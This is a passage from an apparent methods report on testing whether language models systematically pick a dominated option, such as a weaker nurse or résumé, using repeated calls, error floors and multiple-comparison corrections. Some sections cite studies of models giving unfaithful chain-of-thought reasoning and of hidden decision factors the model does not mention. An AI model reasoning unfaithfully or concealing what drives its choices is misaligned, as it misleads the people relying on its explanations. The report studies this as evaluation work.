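| Large prizes | 90 tickets worth $96 | 85 worth $96 and 5 worth $90 |
| Small prizes | 5 worth $14 and 5 worth $12 | 10 worth $12 |

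One gamble dominates another if its chance of winning at least a given amount is never lower, and is higher for some amount. The better gamble has a 90% chance of winning at least $96, compared with the other gamble's 85%, and a 95% chance of winning at least $14, compared with 90%. Their chances of winning at least $90 are equal.

The median participant chose the worse gamble 69% of the time. After correcting for slips, Birnbaum and Bahra estimated that 86 of the 102 participants had a true violation rate above zero, including 39 with a rate of 100%. The model described seven people poorly. One of them violated dominance 20 times on one problem but only three times in 21 blocks on the other, although the model treats the two problems as equivalent.

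The layout of the problem mattered a great deal. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, gave 100 people the same kind of choice in the layout above and in one that split the tickets into four matching rows, so that every row of the better gamble paid at least as much as the same row of the worse one.

| | Observed violations | Estimated true violations | Error rate |
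|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout, first block | 63.5% | 75% | 23% |
| Original layout, last block | 46.5% | 44% | 19% |
| Matching rows, first block | 4.5% | 0% | 6% |
| Matching rows, last block | 10.5% | 0% | 12% |

The estimate of true violations in the top row is higher than the observed rate. Slips go in both directions, so when most people prefer the worse gamble, slips hide more violations than they create. With matching rows, slips could explain every violation. So a preference can be real, in the sense that people repeat it, and still depend on how the options are written.

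Some people violate dominance even when it is easy to see. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, presented each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. The colour of a marble decided the prize, and in the dominance problems the better gamble paid at least as much for every colour. Five of the 22 participants chose the worse gamble more than half the time, and two chose it all 60 times. Those two were almost perfectly consistent on 720 other choices, so carelessness is not a plausible explanation.

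The likely cause is a rule of choosing the safer gamble, which worked elsewhere in the experiment. Nearly every other problem offered a safer gamble, with prizes close together, and a riskier one that paid more on average. In the dominance problems, the safer gamble was always the worse one, so someone who followed this rule without comparing prizes colour by colour would violate dominance every time.

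Results from a later sample of 220 undergraduates, who also faced problems in which the safer gamble was the better one, fit this explanation. Among the 89 who usually favoured the safer gamble, the estimated true violation rates were 45% and 28% on the two problems where it was worse, but only 12% and 6% on the two where it was better. Among the other 131, the rates were around 3% on all four problems.

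A language model tested in fresh contexts can't learn a rule from earlier questions, but it could have learned one in training. If the weaker nurse has the same feature in every pair, the model's answers won't show what that rule is based on.

### Are repeated choices independent?

The true-and-error model relies on answers within a session being related. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober published a rival approach in which a person's preference itself varies from one choice to the next. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), Birnbaum objected that their approach treats each choice as a new random draw from a mixture of preferences.

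If answers are independent, someone who picks B in 30% of answers has a 9% chance (30% × 30%) of picking it twice in a row. In the true-and-error model, the chance is higher whenever the true preference changes between sessions but holds within them. Joe, for example, picks B in 30% of his answers but picks it twice in 20% of blocks. The difference matters because the statistical tests in the rival approach use only the overall rate of each choice, and they can go wrong if the answers are not independent.

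Birnbaum and colleagues tested whether each of their 100 participants made independent choices. If a person's choices were independent draws from unchanging probabilities, blocks far apart in time should differ no more than neighbouring ones. Distant blocks differed more for 87 participants, and the trend was statistically significant for 35, compared with about five expected by chance. The fall in violations from 63.5% to 46.5% also suggests that people changed as they practised. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* reports similar departures from independence in most of its participants.

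Cha, Regenwetter and others defended the assumption in a 2013 reply, which Birnbaum and colleagues cite. They objected that Birnbaum's tests have unknown false-positive rates and that the results do not replicate within the same participant. The 2016 analysis partly addresses the first objection by comparing each person's trend with those produced by randomly shuffling that person's own answers, but it does not settle whether the results replicate.

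Independence, which Birnbaum disputes for people, is a good assumption for repeated calls to a language model on a fixed prompt. When each call starts in a fresh context, nothing carries over from the previous one, so the calls are close to independent by design, apart from the effects of the caches, shared batches and model updates described earlier. The calls therefore lack the common state on which the true-and-error model depends.

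### One prompt tells the model nothing new

Suppose a language model picks B with probability q on a fixed prompt, independently on each call. Two calls then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The formulas for the error rate and p give e = q and p = 0 if q is below 50%, and e = 1 − q and p = 1 if q is above 50%.

If the violation rate is 30%, the true-and-error model's estimate is that the language model truly prefers A and errs 30% of the time. At a violation rate of 70%, the estimate changes to a true preference for B, with the same error rate. The estimated true preference is just the majority answer, and the error rate is the share of minority answers. The fit is therefore perfect however many calls the auditor makes, but it adds no information beyond the violation rate.

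The method can help only when the auditor applies it across many pairs of nurses, treating each pair as the method would otherwise treat a person. Then p is the share of pairs on which the language model truly prefers B. But the equal-error version also assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. This assumption is hard to defend for language models because their answers vary far more when the margin is small.

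Suppose half the pairs have a violation rate of 0% and the other half have one of 50%, because the language model can't tell those nurses apart. The overall violation rate is 25%. The reversal rate is also 25%, since half the pairs never produce a reversal and the others produce one half the time. The formulas give:

e = (1 − √0.5)/2 = 14.6%

p = (25% − 14.6%)/0.707 = 14.6%

The true-and-error model estimates true violations on about 15% of pairs, although the language model doesn't favour B on any of them. The fit doesn't reveal this mistake, because both kinds of reversal are equally common and the predicted shares of all four answer patterns match the data exactly.

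Two calls per pair reveal only the average violation rate and how widely the rates vary across pairs. The variance of those rates is the share of pairs with B both times minus the square of the overall violation rate. In this example it is 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625, a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The average and spread would be the same if half the pairs had violation rates of 0% and half had 50%, or if 85% had rates of 14.6% and 15% had 85.4%. The equal-error version produces the second distribution.

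More calls per pair separate them. With 20 calls on each pair, the two explanations predict very different counts:

| Choices of B in 20 calls | Half the pairs at 0%, half at 50% | Equal-error estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% of pairs | 4% of pairs |
| 1 to 6 | 3% | 80% |
| 7 to 13 | 44% | 2% |
| 14 to 20 | 3% | 14% |

An auditor who plots these counts would see the near-ties clustered around ten choices of B, where the equal-error version predicts hardly any pairs. With enough calls, the correction is hardly needed, because the auditor can read each pair's violation rate directly and estimate how many pairs are above 50% without assuming a common error rate. The auditor should do this separately for each order, because position bias can also produce an average of 50% across orders.

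### Separate error rates for each order

Position bias breaks the true-and-error model if the two calls show the nurses in opposite orders. The language model from earlier examples picks B in 62% of calls when B comes first and 8% when B comes second, so with one call in each order, 60% of pairs of answers are reversals. The formula for the error rate then requires the square root of a negative number, because independent slips at a single rate can't reverse more than 50% of pairs. The reversals are also lopsided, with the language model picking whichever nurse comes first in 57% of pairs and whichever comes second in 3%.

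Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, allows the error rate to differ depending on whether the better text comes first or second. Li had six language models compare 100 texts of each of five types, including poems, slogans and meaningless paragraphs. The texts had no known correct ranking, so Li inferred the error rates from how consistent the verdicts were with one another.

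Each text scores +1 for every text it beats and −1 for every text it loses to. If the two orders give different results, the comparison counts as 0. With 100 texts and no errors, the scores would be 99, 97, 95 and so on down to −99. Li measures how far the actual scores depart from this sequence, then simulates different error rates to find which produce the same departure.

For ChatGPT (GPT-4.1 mini) on short poems, the estimated error rate was 13% assuming the same rate for both orders. With separate rates, it was 15.5% when the better poem came first and 10% when it came second. Both versions underpredict how often swapping the poems changed the verdict in the same data. The single rate implies a change in 22.6% of comparisons and the separate rates imply 22.4%, but the observed figure was 39%.

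Near-ties probably explain the gap. If position decides the comparison between two poems of similar quality, the two orders disagree and both poems get zero. A poem in the middle of the ranking then gets no credit for beating a slightly worse poem and no penalty for losing to a slightly better one, so its score hardly changes. Li's method would miss many of these disagreements because it uses only the scores. Like the equal-error version of the true-and-error model, it also has the weakness of applying one error rate to easy and hard comparisons alike.

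The estimates were also sensitive to wording. Each of three changes to the prompt, such as leaving out the type of text, raised or lowered the estimated error rate by more than a third of its value on average.

The larger problem for a dominance audit is that Li's estimate of the error rate comes entirely from the consistency of the verdicts. A language model that ranked every weaker nurse above every stronger one, every time and in both orders, would get an error rate of zero. An auditor with dominance pairs already knows the right answer and can count the violations in each order.

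### One score plus noise

In random-utility models, each option has a fixed score, every call adds random noise to both scores, and the option with the higher total is chosen. These models do not separate true preferences from slips. The two-option formula with a margin and a boost for the option listed first is one of them. In that formula, a violation rate of 30% with no position bias corresponds to a margin of 0.85 in favour of A.

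Slips then become more common as the margin shrinks, which fits language models better than a constant error rate does. Of the pairs that misled the equal-error version, half have a margin of zero and half have a large positive one. The goal is to estimate the share of pairs with a negative margin, which is zero here.

This approach also gives an upper limit on the violations that ordinary noise can produce. If a language model gives no criterion a negative weight, the margin on a dominance pair is never below zero. Position can still push the violation rate close to 100% in one order, but the average over both orders can't exceed 50%, because the rate in the other order is at least as far below 50% as the first is above it.

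Li tried such a model too, adding a position term to the score difference, and found it less coherent than the method based on wins and losses. In many cases the best value of the term lay at the edge of the range Li searched. This is more a reason to doubt how Li estimated the term than to doubt the term itself, because Li chose the value that made the texts' scores most or least spread out, not the one that best predicted the verdicts. The term is a shift in log-odds, so a value of 0.25 would move an even choice from 50% to only 56%, and doesn't mean an error rate of 25%.

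### Several orderings in one language model

A single score per option may be too simple. Chawla and colleagues found more contradictions among language models' preferences than one noisy ordering would produce. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive in a traffic accident, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

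The evidence against a single ordering is stronger in some cases than in others. The median excess of contradictions across prompt versions, measured on the probability scale, ranged from about 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the traffic dilemmas to 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Even the smallest excess was statistically significant. However, the test uses each item's average win rate to approximate its hidden score, and this approximation could account for some of the smaller excesses.

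As an alternative, they propose that each language model contains several orderings, each consistent in itself. For every comparison it draws one ordering at random and then chooses by that ordering's scores, with some noise:

P(i beats j) = Σ πₖ × Pₖ(i beats j)

Here πₖ is the probability of drawing ordering k, and Pₖ is the chance that i wins under it.

Questions with correct answers show what such an ordering can look like. DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities. Denver, the 19th largest city in the country, came 41st of the 50 in the ordering with the most weight. In two others, with weights of 29% and 12%, it came third and nearly level with New York. The fitted model describes a few definite and incompatible beliefs about Denver, which would look like vague uncertainty if the orderings were averaged.

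Chawla and colleagues checked whether the extra orderings were just fitting noise by holding out a fifth of the item pairs at a time and predicting the choices on them. The mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest for traffic dilemmas and isotope half-lives. They were small or absent for jokes and city populations, even though several of those fits used two or more orderings. The number of orderings in a fit is therefore weak evidence by itself that the extra orderings reflect more than noise.

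These tests were for circular preferences, not dominance violations. When A dominates B, switching between sets of non-negative weights can't make B beat A, so a mixture could explain a preference for B only if at least one of its orderings ranks B above A.

### A rule that applies 30% of the time

A violation rate of 30% might therefore mean that the language model usually compares the nurses properly but in 30% of calls follows a rule that always favors B, such as "choose the less experienced applicant, who is less likely to leave". The true-and-error model would treat these choices as slips, and a random-utility model would treat them as noise around a preference for A, so neither would indicate that a definite rule produced them.

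Repeating the prompt can't show whether a violation comes from a rule or a slip. If the model picks its rule anew on each call, a 30% chance of a rule that always picks B produces the same sequences of answers as a 30% chance of a slip. The mixture model of Chawla and colleagues has the same limit, because it draws a new ordering for each comparison and uses only the number of wins for each pair. It can detect separate orderings only from the pattern of results across different pairs.

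Varying the pairs is the first way to look for a hidden rule. The table compares three explanations that all give a 30% violation rate when B has one year less experience than A. In the noisy-score column, each extra year adds the same amount to the margin, and a certificate adds as much as two years. Under the hidden rule, the model compares certificates if experience is equal.

| Difference between A and B | One noisy score | Hidden rule in 30% of calls | Coin flip in 60% of calls |
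|---|---|---|---|
| B has one year less | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B has two years less | 16% | 30% | 30% |
| B has three years less | 7% | 30% | 30% |
| Same experience, B has one certificate fewer | 16% | 0% | 30% |

If the violation rate falls as the gap in experience widens, noise is the simpler explanation. If the rate stays at 30% for every gap and drops to zero when experience is equal, the language model is probably responding to experience in the wrong direction in some calls. Real results would be less clear, because the model might respond this way only above a certain number of years, and noise would add some violations whatever the gap.

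Asking about several pairs in one call can show whether violations occur together. Suppose each prompt contains two unrelated dominance pairs, and the language model applies a single rule throughout each call. If that rule violates dominance in 30% of calls, both pairs would show violations in 30% of calls, compared with 9% if the violations were independent. The two answers would then share a common state, as the true-and-error model assumes for people within a session, so its formulas would be informative again. But the first answer stays in view while the language model writes the second, and it might repeat its earlier reasoning for consistency. Clustered violations would therefore show that the two answers are linked, but not that one rule had been in place from the start.

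With an open model that reasons before answering, an auditor can look for when the model makes its choice. The auditor stops the reasoning partway, generates 20 continuations from the same unfinished text, and repeats this for many texts. If the model has already settled on a rule, nearly all continuations of a given text will end in the same choice, A for some texts and B for others. If the violations come from slips at the end, about 30% of the continuations of each text will end in B.

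The written reasoning may also help identify the rule. Chawla and colleagues suggest sorting such texts by topic or examining the model's internal activity, because nothing besides the choices yet confirms that their fitted orderings exist. They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. If the language model chooses B mostly in calls where it describes A as overqualified, that would support a hidden rule, but it wouldn't show whether the remark led to the choice or merely accompanied it.

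## What violation rate counts as systematic

Calling a model's violations systematic could mean that the model sometimes picks the weaker nurse, B, that it picks B more often than ordinary slips would explain, or that it prefers B to the stronger nurse, A. Each claim needs a different amount of evidence. The table assumes 20 calls in each order and an error floor of 5%.

| Claim | Violations needed | Chance of that result if the claim is false |
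|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes picks B | 1 in any call | 0% |
| It picks B more often than the error floor, in both orders | 4 of 20 in each order | At most 1.6% |
| It picks B more often than not, in both orders | 15 of 20 in each order | At most 2.1% |

One violation is enough to support the weakest claim if the files are sound and the auditor has read the answer correctly. But a model that samples its answers will occasionally pick B on almost any pair, about once in 150 calls even with a margin of 5 at T = 1.

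### More often than the error floor

If calls are independent and each produces a violation with probability p, the binomial formula gives the chance of at least k violations in n calls:

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i calls out of n. With a 5% floor, slips alone produce an average of one violation in 20 calls. They produce three or more in 7.5% of 20-call tests and four or more in 1.6%. Researchers usually accept a false-alarm risk of up to 5%, so the cut-off is four violations.

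If a pair passes in both orders, the violation is systematic, meaning that it recurs more often than the floor allows whichever nurse comes first. But passing doesn't show that the model prefers B. A model that leans toward A but picks B in 38% of calls would pass in both orders about 95% of the time. A model that follows a rule favouring B in 30% of its calls would usually pass too.

### More often than not

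To show that the model prefers B, the auditor has to rule out random choice. A fair coin gives 14 or more heads in 20 tosses 5.8% of the time and 15 or more 2.1% of the time, so the cut-off is 15 choices of B out of 20.

The auditor needs no further correction for testing two orders. Running two tests raises the risk of a false alarm when either one can set it off, but here B has to reach 15 in both orders. If the claim is false, B's true rate is 50% or less in at least one order, and B reaches 15 in that order at most 2.1% of the time, whatever happens in the other. The same reasoning applies to the requirement of four violations in each order.

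The rule is strict. A model that picks B in 80% of calls in both orders meets it only 65% of the time, while one that picks B in 90% meets it 98% of the time. The rule also excludes models that favor B on average but depend heavily on position, such as the earlier example with violation rates of 92% and 38% in the two orders. To show only that a model favors B on average, the auditor can pool the 40 calls and require at least 26 violations, which has a false-alarm risk of 4%.

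### How many calls a test needs

Twenty calls in one order will often miss a moderate violation rate. If the true rate is 20%, the count reaches four only 59% of the time, and if it is 10%, only 13% of the time. These are sample sizes for about an 80% chance of detection against a 5% floor:

| True violation rate | Calls | Violations needed | False-alarm risk | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
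| 20% | 27 | 4 | 4.4% | 82% |
| 10% | 169 | 14 | 4.5% | 81% |

*FRACTION*, the protocol of a German drug trial, uses the design in the top row to test whether 20% of patients respond to a treatment, against a baseline of 5%. A claim about both orders needs the top row's number of calls in each order, and if the true rate is 20%, the chance of passing both tests is only 67%.

Adding calls can make a test weaker. With 28 calls, the cut-off is still four and the chance of detecting a 20% rate is 84%. With 29, the risk of four or more slips exceeds 5%, so the cut-off rises to five and the chance of detection drops to 72%. Howman (2013), in *A discussion of an issue relating to sample sizes*, attributes this erratic behaviour to counts being whole numbers, and notes that slightly changing the accepted risks can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. An auditor should therefore calculate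 the exact risks for several sample sizes before choosing one.

### What zero violations can rule out

A model that never picks B in 20 calls may still have a substantial violation rate. If the true rate were 14%, 20 calls would produce no violations about 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. So the auditor can rule out only rates above about 14%.

If an event never occurs in n trials, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the safety of treatments, recommends this rule for samples above 30. By the exact calculation, an auditor needs 59 calls without a violation to rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out 1%. The guide also recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. In a dominance audit, this means checking that the test can detect deliberately planted violations.

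The usual error bar fails completely here. It adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate, so zero violations give an interval from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found this collapse in results from a real benchmark with 20 questions. They also simulated tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

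(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For zero violations in 20 calls, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0% to 16%. Its upper end is higher than the one-sided bound of 14% because it allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end instead of 5% at one.

A claim that a model has no systematic violations should come with the smallest violation rate the test could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran did the equivalent in their search for demographic bias. Before running an extended test, they chose 0.067 rank positions, an effect reported in an earlier study, as the effect size to rule out. In hiring, the extra data put an upper bound of 0.052 positions on any ranking penalty, so they could rule out a penalty of 0.067. In lending and medical triage, the smallest effects they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 remained possible.

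### Testing a thousand pairs

A 1.6% risk is small for one pair but not for a large audit. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs and the model slips on each at exactly the 5% floor. One call per pair produces about 50 violations by chance. Twenty calls per pair, all in one order, give these results:

| Violations required | False flags among 1,000 pairs | Chance of catching a 20% rate | Chance of catching a 50% rate |
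|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 16 | 59% | 99.9% |
| 5 of 20 | 2.6 | 37% | 99% |
| 6 of 20 | 0.3 | 20% | 98% |

Raising the cut-off from four to six removes nearly all the false flags and hardly affects the detection of pairs with high violation rates, but a cut-off of six misses four in five pairs with a violation rate of 20%.

Requiring a pair to reach the cut-off in both orders adds little protection against false flags when position bias is strong. If slips occurred at 5% in both orders, the four-violation rule would falsely flag only about one pair in 4,000. But if position bias makes B win nearly every call when B comes first, every pair reaches the cut-off in that order, and 5% slips in the other order again produce about 16 false flags per 1,000 pairs.

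Instead of fixing a cut-off, the auditor can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged pairs that are false. The standard method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For each pair, the auditor calculates a p-value, here the chance that slips alone would produce at least as many violations as the pair had. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which:

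k-th p-value ≤ k × q/m

Here m is the number of pairs and q is the acceptable share of false flags. The auditor then flags the first k pairs.

The procedure requires less evidence on each pair when violations are widespread. With 1,000 pairs and q = 5%, it can flag every pair with six or more violations if there are at least seven such pairs. It can lower the cut-off to five violations if at least 52 pairs have five or more, because chance would produce about 2.6 such pairs, which is 5% of 52.

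Holm's method limits the risk of falsely flagging even one pair. With 1,000 pairs and a 5% risk, it would require about seven violations in 20 to flag a pair. It suits an auditor who plans to publish a single damning example, while false-discovery control suits one who wants a list of pairs to examine. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that applies either method to every comparison, so that users can't correct only the ones they want to report.

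Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring results show how correcting for multiple comparisons can change a verdict. Models rated applicants with names associated with Black Americans 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), which would be statistically significant on its own. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for all 36 planned comparisons, neither this difference nor any other was significant. Vohra and Ravikiran describe the result as below the threshold, not as zero.

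### Retesting the flagged pairs

Retesting flagged pairs with new calls removes most false flags and adds few calls to the total. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 pairs have a true violation rate of 30% and the other 980 are at the 5% floor. The four-violation rule flags about 18 of the 20 real cases and 16 false ones. If the auditor makes 20 new calls on each flagged pair and reapplies the rule, about 16 real cases remain, and the expected number of false ones is 0.25. The first round takes 20,000 calls and the second about 670.

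The second verdict has to use only the new calls. The auditor selected the pairs because their first counts were high, so those counts are biased upward. Pairs whose true violation rate is at the 5% floor, but which reach the cut-off by luck, average 21% in the first round and about 5% in the second.

### Uncertainty in the error floor

The auditor has to estimate the floor from control pairs, though so far we have taken it to be exactly 5%. If the model picks B in 20 of 400 control calls, the 95% interval runs from 3.3% to 7.6%. With a floor of 7.6% and 20 calls per pair, the four-violation rule would wrongly flag 61 of 1,000 pairs instead of 16. A cautious auditor can use the upper end of the interval as the floor, which raises the cut-off to five violations.

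The floor may also vary from pair to pair. If the model never slips on half the pairs and slips 10% of the time on the other half, the average is still 5%, but the four-violation rule flags about 66 pairs. Their violation rates are above the average floor, but the excess comes from ordinary slips.

The auditor can detect this problem by applying the whole procedure to the control pairs. If the rule should flag 1.6% of them but flags 7%, slips are uneven and the cut-off is too low. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check. It compares two samples of answers from the same model, so any difference it detects must be a false positive.

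### Why more calls don't replace more pairs

An auditor who wants to generalise from the tested nurses to others cannot treat 20 calls on one pair as observations of 20 different pairs.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population has to be larger because a different set of questions would have given a different result. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise distinguishes between the noise that comes from asking the same question again and the noise that comes from the choice of questions.

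*GYROval* gives a formula for how much repeated observations overlap. The variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (calls per pair − 1)

Here ρ measures how much more similar answers about the same pair are than answers about different pairs. Suppose an auditor makes 20 calls on each of 50 pairs, finds an overall violation rate of 10%, and estimates ρ at 0.5. The design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 calls carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. The margin of error is six percentage points, whereas treating all the calls as independent would give 1.9.

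Standard errors can also be too small on real tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated them for Anthropic models' scores on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

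One remedy is to resample whole pairs. The auditor draws 50 pairs at random from the 50 tested, allowing repeats, and calculates the overall rate from all 20 calls for each pair drawn. The auditor repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of these rates gives the interval. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used this method on 15 tasks with five attempts each. Treating the attempts as independent would have made the intervals about 1.5 times too narrow. With so few tasks, even the wider intervals are approximate, and *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for a related method.

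More calls per pair help only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling six cuts it by five-ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. An auditor who wants the average violation rate across all nurses should therefore use most of the available calls on new pairs, while one who wants to prove a violation on a particular pair needs more calls on that pair.

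### Thresholds in use

Published studies draw the line in different ways, and each kind of threshold can hide something.

| Threshold | Example | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the violation | A score changes by more than 0.25 when it should stay the same | Small errors that occur in nearly every case |
| Statistical significance | Slips alone would rarely produce the result | How large the violation rate is |
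| Majority | B wins more than half the calls in both orders | A rule that applies in 30% of calls |
| Required accuracy | The model is right on 95% of pairs | Whether the errors are slips or follow a rule |

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) measure the size of each violation in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They rotated or mirrored 200,000 chess positions in ways that shouldn't affect the outcome and compared a strong chess program's evaluations, which range from −1 to 1. The largest change exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, 0.25 in 0.6% and 0.75 in 0.02%. The program was deterministic, so sampling noise can't explain the changes, but the choice of cut-off determines whether its failure rate is about 20% or almost zero.

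A significance test has the opposite weakness, because with enough data even a trivial effect passes. Chawla and colleagues found statistically significant contradictions in nearly every combination of model and task, but significance doesn't show how large the contradictions were. A violation rate of 5.2% against a floor of 5% would become significant after enough calls, though the difference would matter little to a hospital.

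A required accuracy, such as the 0.95 benchmark that Castleman and colleagues use, is a standard of performance that a model can miss through slips alone.

Some studies combine criteria. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for factors that influence a model's decisions but that the model doesn't mention. A factor counts only if its effect is statistically significant and the model rarely cites it as a reason. The cut-off for "rarely" is 30% of the responses where changing the factor changed the decision. The method also saves model calls by stopping tests of a factor early when more data is very unlikely to make the result significant.

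### Arcuschin's rule for paired questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, combined three conditions to identify systematic contradictions in repeated answers. They asked models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. They collected ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7.

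A pair was flagged only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. Since the correct answers are opposite, at least 15 of the 20 answers had to be the same. The answers to all questions of the same kind, such as those comparing the lengths of books, also had to lean at least five points toward "yes" or "no", and the question with the lower accuracy had to be the one whose correct answer went against this lean.

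The first condition alone would not rule out chance, because a model that tossed a fair coin for every answer would give the same answer 15 or more times in 4.1% of pairs, or about 200 of the 4,834. The second condition prevents most of these false positives. A group contains up to 100 pairs, or 2,000 answers, and with that many, coin tosses would almost never move the share of "yes" answers by five points. But in a group where the model does favor one answer, a pair on which it has almost no preference can still reach 15 by chance.

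Arcuschin and colleagues therefore retested the flagged pairs from the eight models with the lowest rates, using 100 answers per question. On average, 76.5% of the pairs still met the conditions. The share ranged from 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 to 100% for two other models. One of those two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget, had only two flagged pairs. Its published interval is 100% to 100%, but the Wilson interval for two pairs out of two is 34% to 100%.

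The overall share of flagged pairs ranged from 0.04% for that version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's share barely changed with temperature, staying between 12.7% and 13.7%, but it fell from 17.0% to 10.2% when the required accuracy difference was raised from 40 to 60 points. The paper states that the ranking of models stayed the same under all 20 combinations of thresholds it tried, but its table shows exceptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a higher rate than Gemini 1.5 Pro at 40 points (10.1% against 7.6%) and a slightly lower one at 60 (5.4% against 5.6%). The gap between the worst and best models remained large.

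An auditor can't apply this rule directly to the nurses. The rule requires 15 matching answers across both versions of a question, so a model that leans toward the word "no" can qualify by giving that answer ten times out of ten to one version and five times out of ten to the other. The equivalent in a dominance test is a model that leans toward whichever option comes first in the prompt. To show a preference for B, a model must choose B 15 times in each order.

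### False alarms, misses and what to report

The right cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake could do. A false alarm could lead a hospital to abandon sound software or a researcher to announce a hidden rule that doesn't exist. A miss leaves a faulty rule in use, and because the rule is stable, it can harm the same kind of applicant every time.

Suppose ten of 1,000 pairs have a true violation rate of 20% and the rest are at the 5% floor. If each pair gets one round of 20 calls in a single order, the four-violation rule flags about six real cases and 16 false ones, so only 27% of its flags are correct. The six-violation rule raises that to 86% but finds only two of the ten real cases. A hospital that can have a recruiter check each flagged pair might prefer the four-violation rule, while a researcher who wants to show that a model's stated criteria are incomplete should prefer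 six, or four with a retest.

A violation rate that doesn't count as systematic can still be unacceptable. If a hospital uses a model to make 2,000 clear comparisons between nurses a year, and the model errs in 5% of them, it picks the weaker nurse about 100 times. Fluri and colleagues argue that a model that often contradicts itself shouldn't be trusted with high-stakes decisions, even if the contradictions come only from randomness.

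A verdict also discards information. With a cut-off of four, one more violation changes the verdict on a pair, although the evidence hardly changes:

| Violations in 20 calls | Rate | 95% Wilson interval | Above a 5% floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 16% | Not shown |
| 3 | 15% | 5% to 36% | Not shown |
| 4 | 20% | 8% to 42% | Yes |
| 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% | Yes |
| 15 | 75% | 53% to 89% | Yes |

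Auditors should therefore publish the following with any verdict: the violation rate and its interval for each order, the number of calls and pairs, the estimated floor and its interval, and the correction for multiple tests. A hospital that can tolerate a 10% violation rate could then apply its own standard to the same data. If the model made three or four violations in 20 calls, the hospital couldn't yet tell whether it meets that standard.

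## What published tests of dominance have found

Researchers have tested language models on dominance with résumés, criminal records, investment portfolios and gambles. Results ranged from none of twelve models leaning toward the dominated portfolio to a small model picking the weaker résumé in nearly one pair in five. These figures measure different things because the studies had different designs. The order effects reported by Yin and colleagues and by Vohra and Ravikiran aren't violation rates for dominance pairs, because the first study compared options of similar quality and the second measured average rank positions.

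### Résumés that differ by one to three qualifications

Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions for 25 job titles from a recruitment site. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote résumés that met exactly the required qualifications for a job. They then removed one to three required qualifications to make a weaker version, or added one to three preferred qualifications to make a stronger version. This produced 1,202 pairs in which both candidates had names from the same demographic group.

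Nine models compared the pairs. Each wrote a justification of one or two sentences, then chose a candidate or abstained.

| Model | Correct, k = 1 | Correct, k = 2 | Correct, k = 3 | Share of errors that were wrong choices | Approximate violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 98% | 99% | 7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 96% | 99% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 95% | 98% | 6% | 0.4% |
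| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 93% | 97% | 16% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 95% | 98% | 12% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 89% | 93% | 6% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 76% | 77% | 65% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 82% | 92% | 7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 72% | 82% | 6% | 2.0% |

Each accuracy figure is an average over two sets of résumés, each generated by a different model. The last column is a model's average error rate multiplied by the share of its errors in which it chose the weaker candidate. In the remaining errors, the model abstained.

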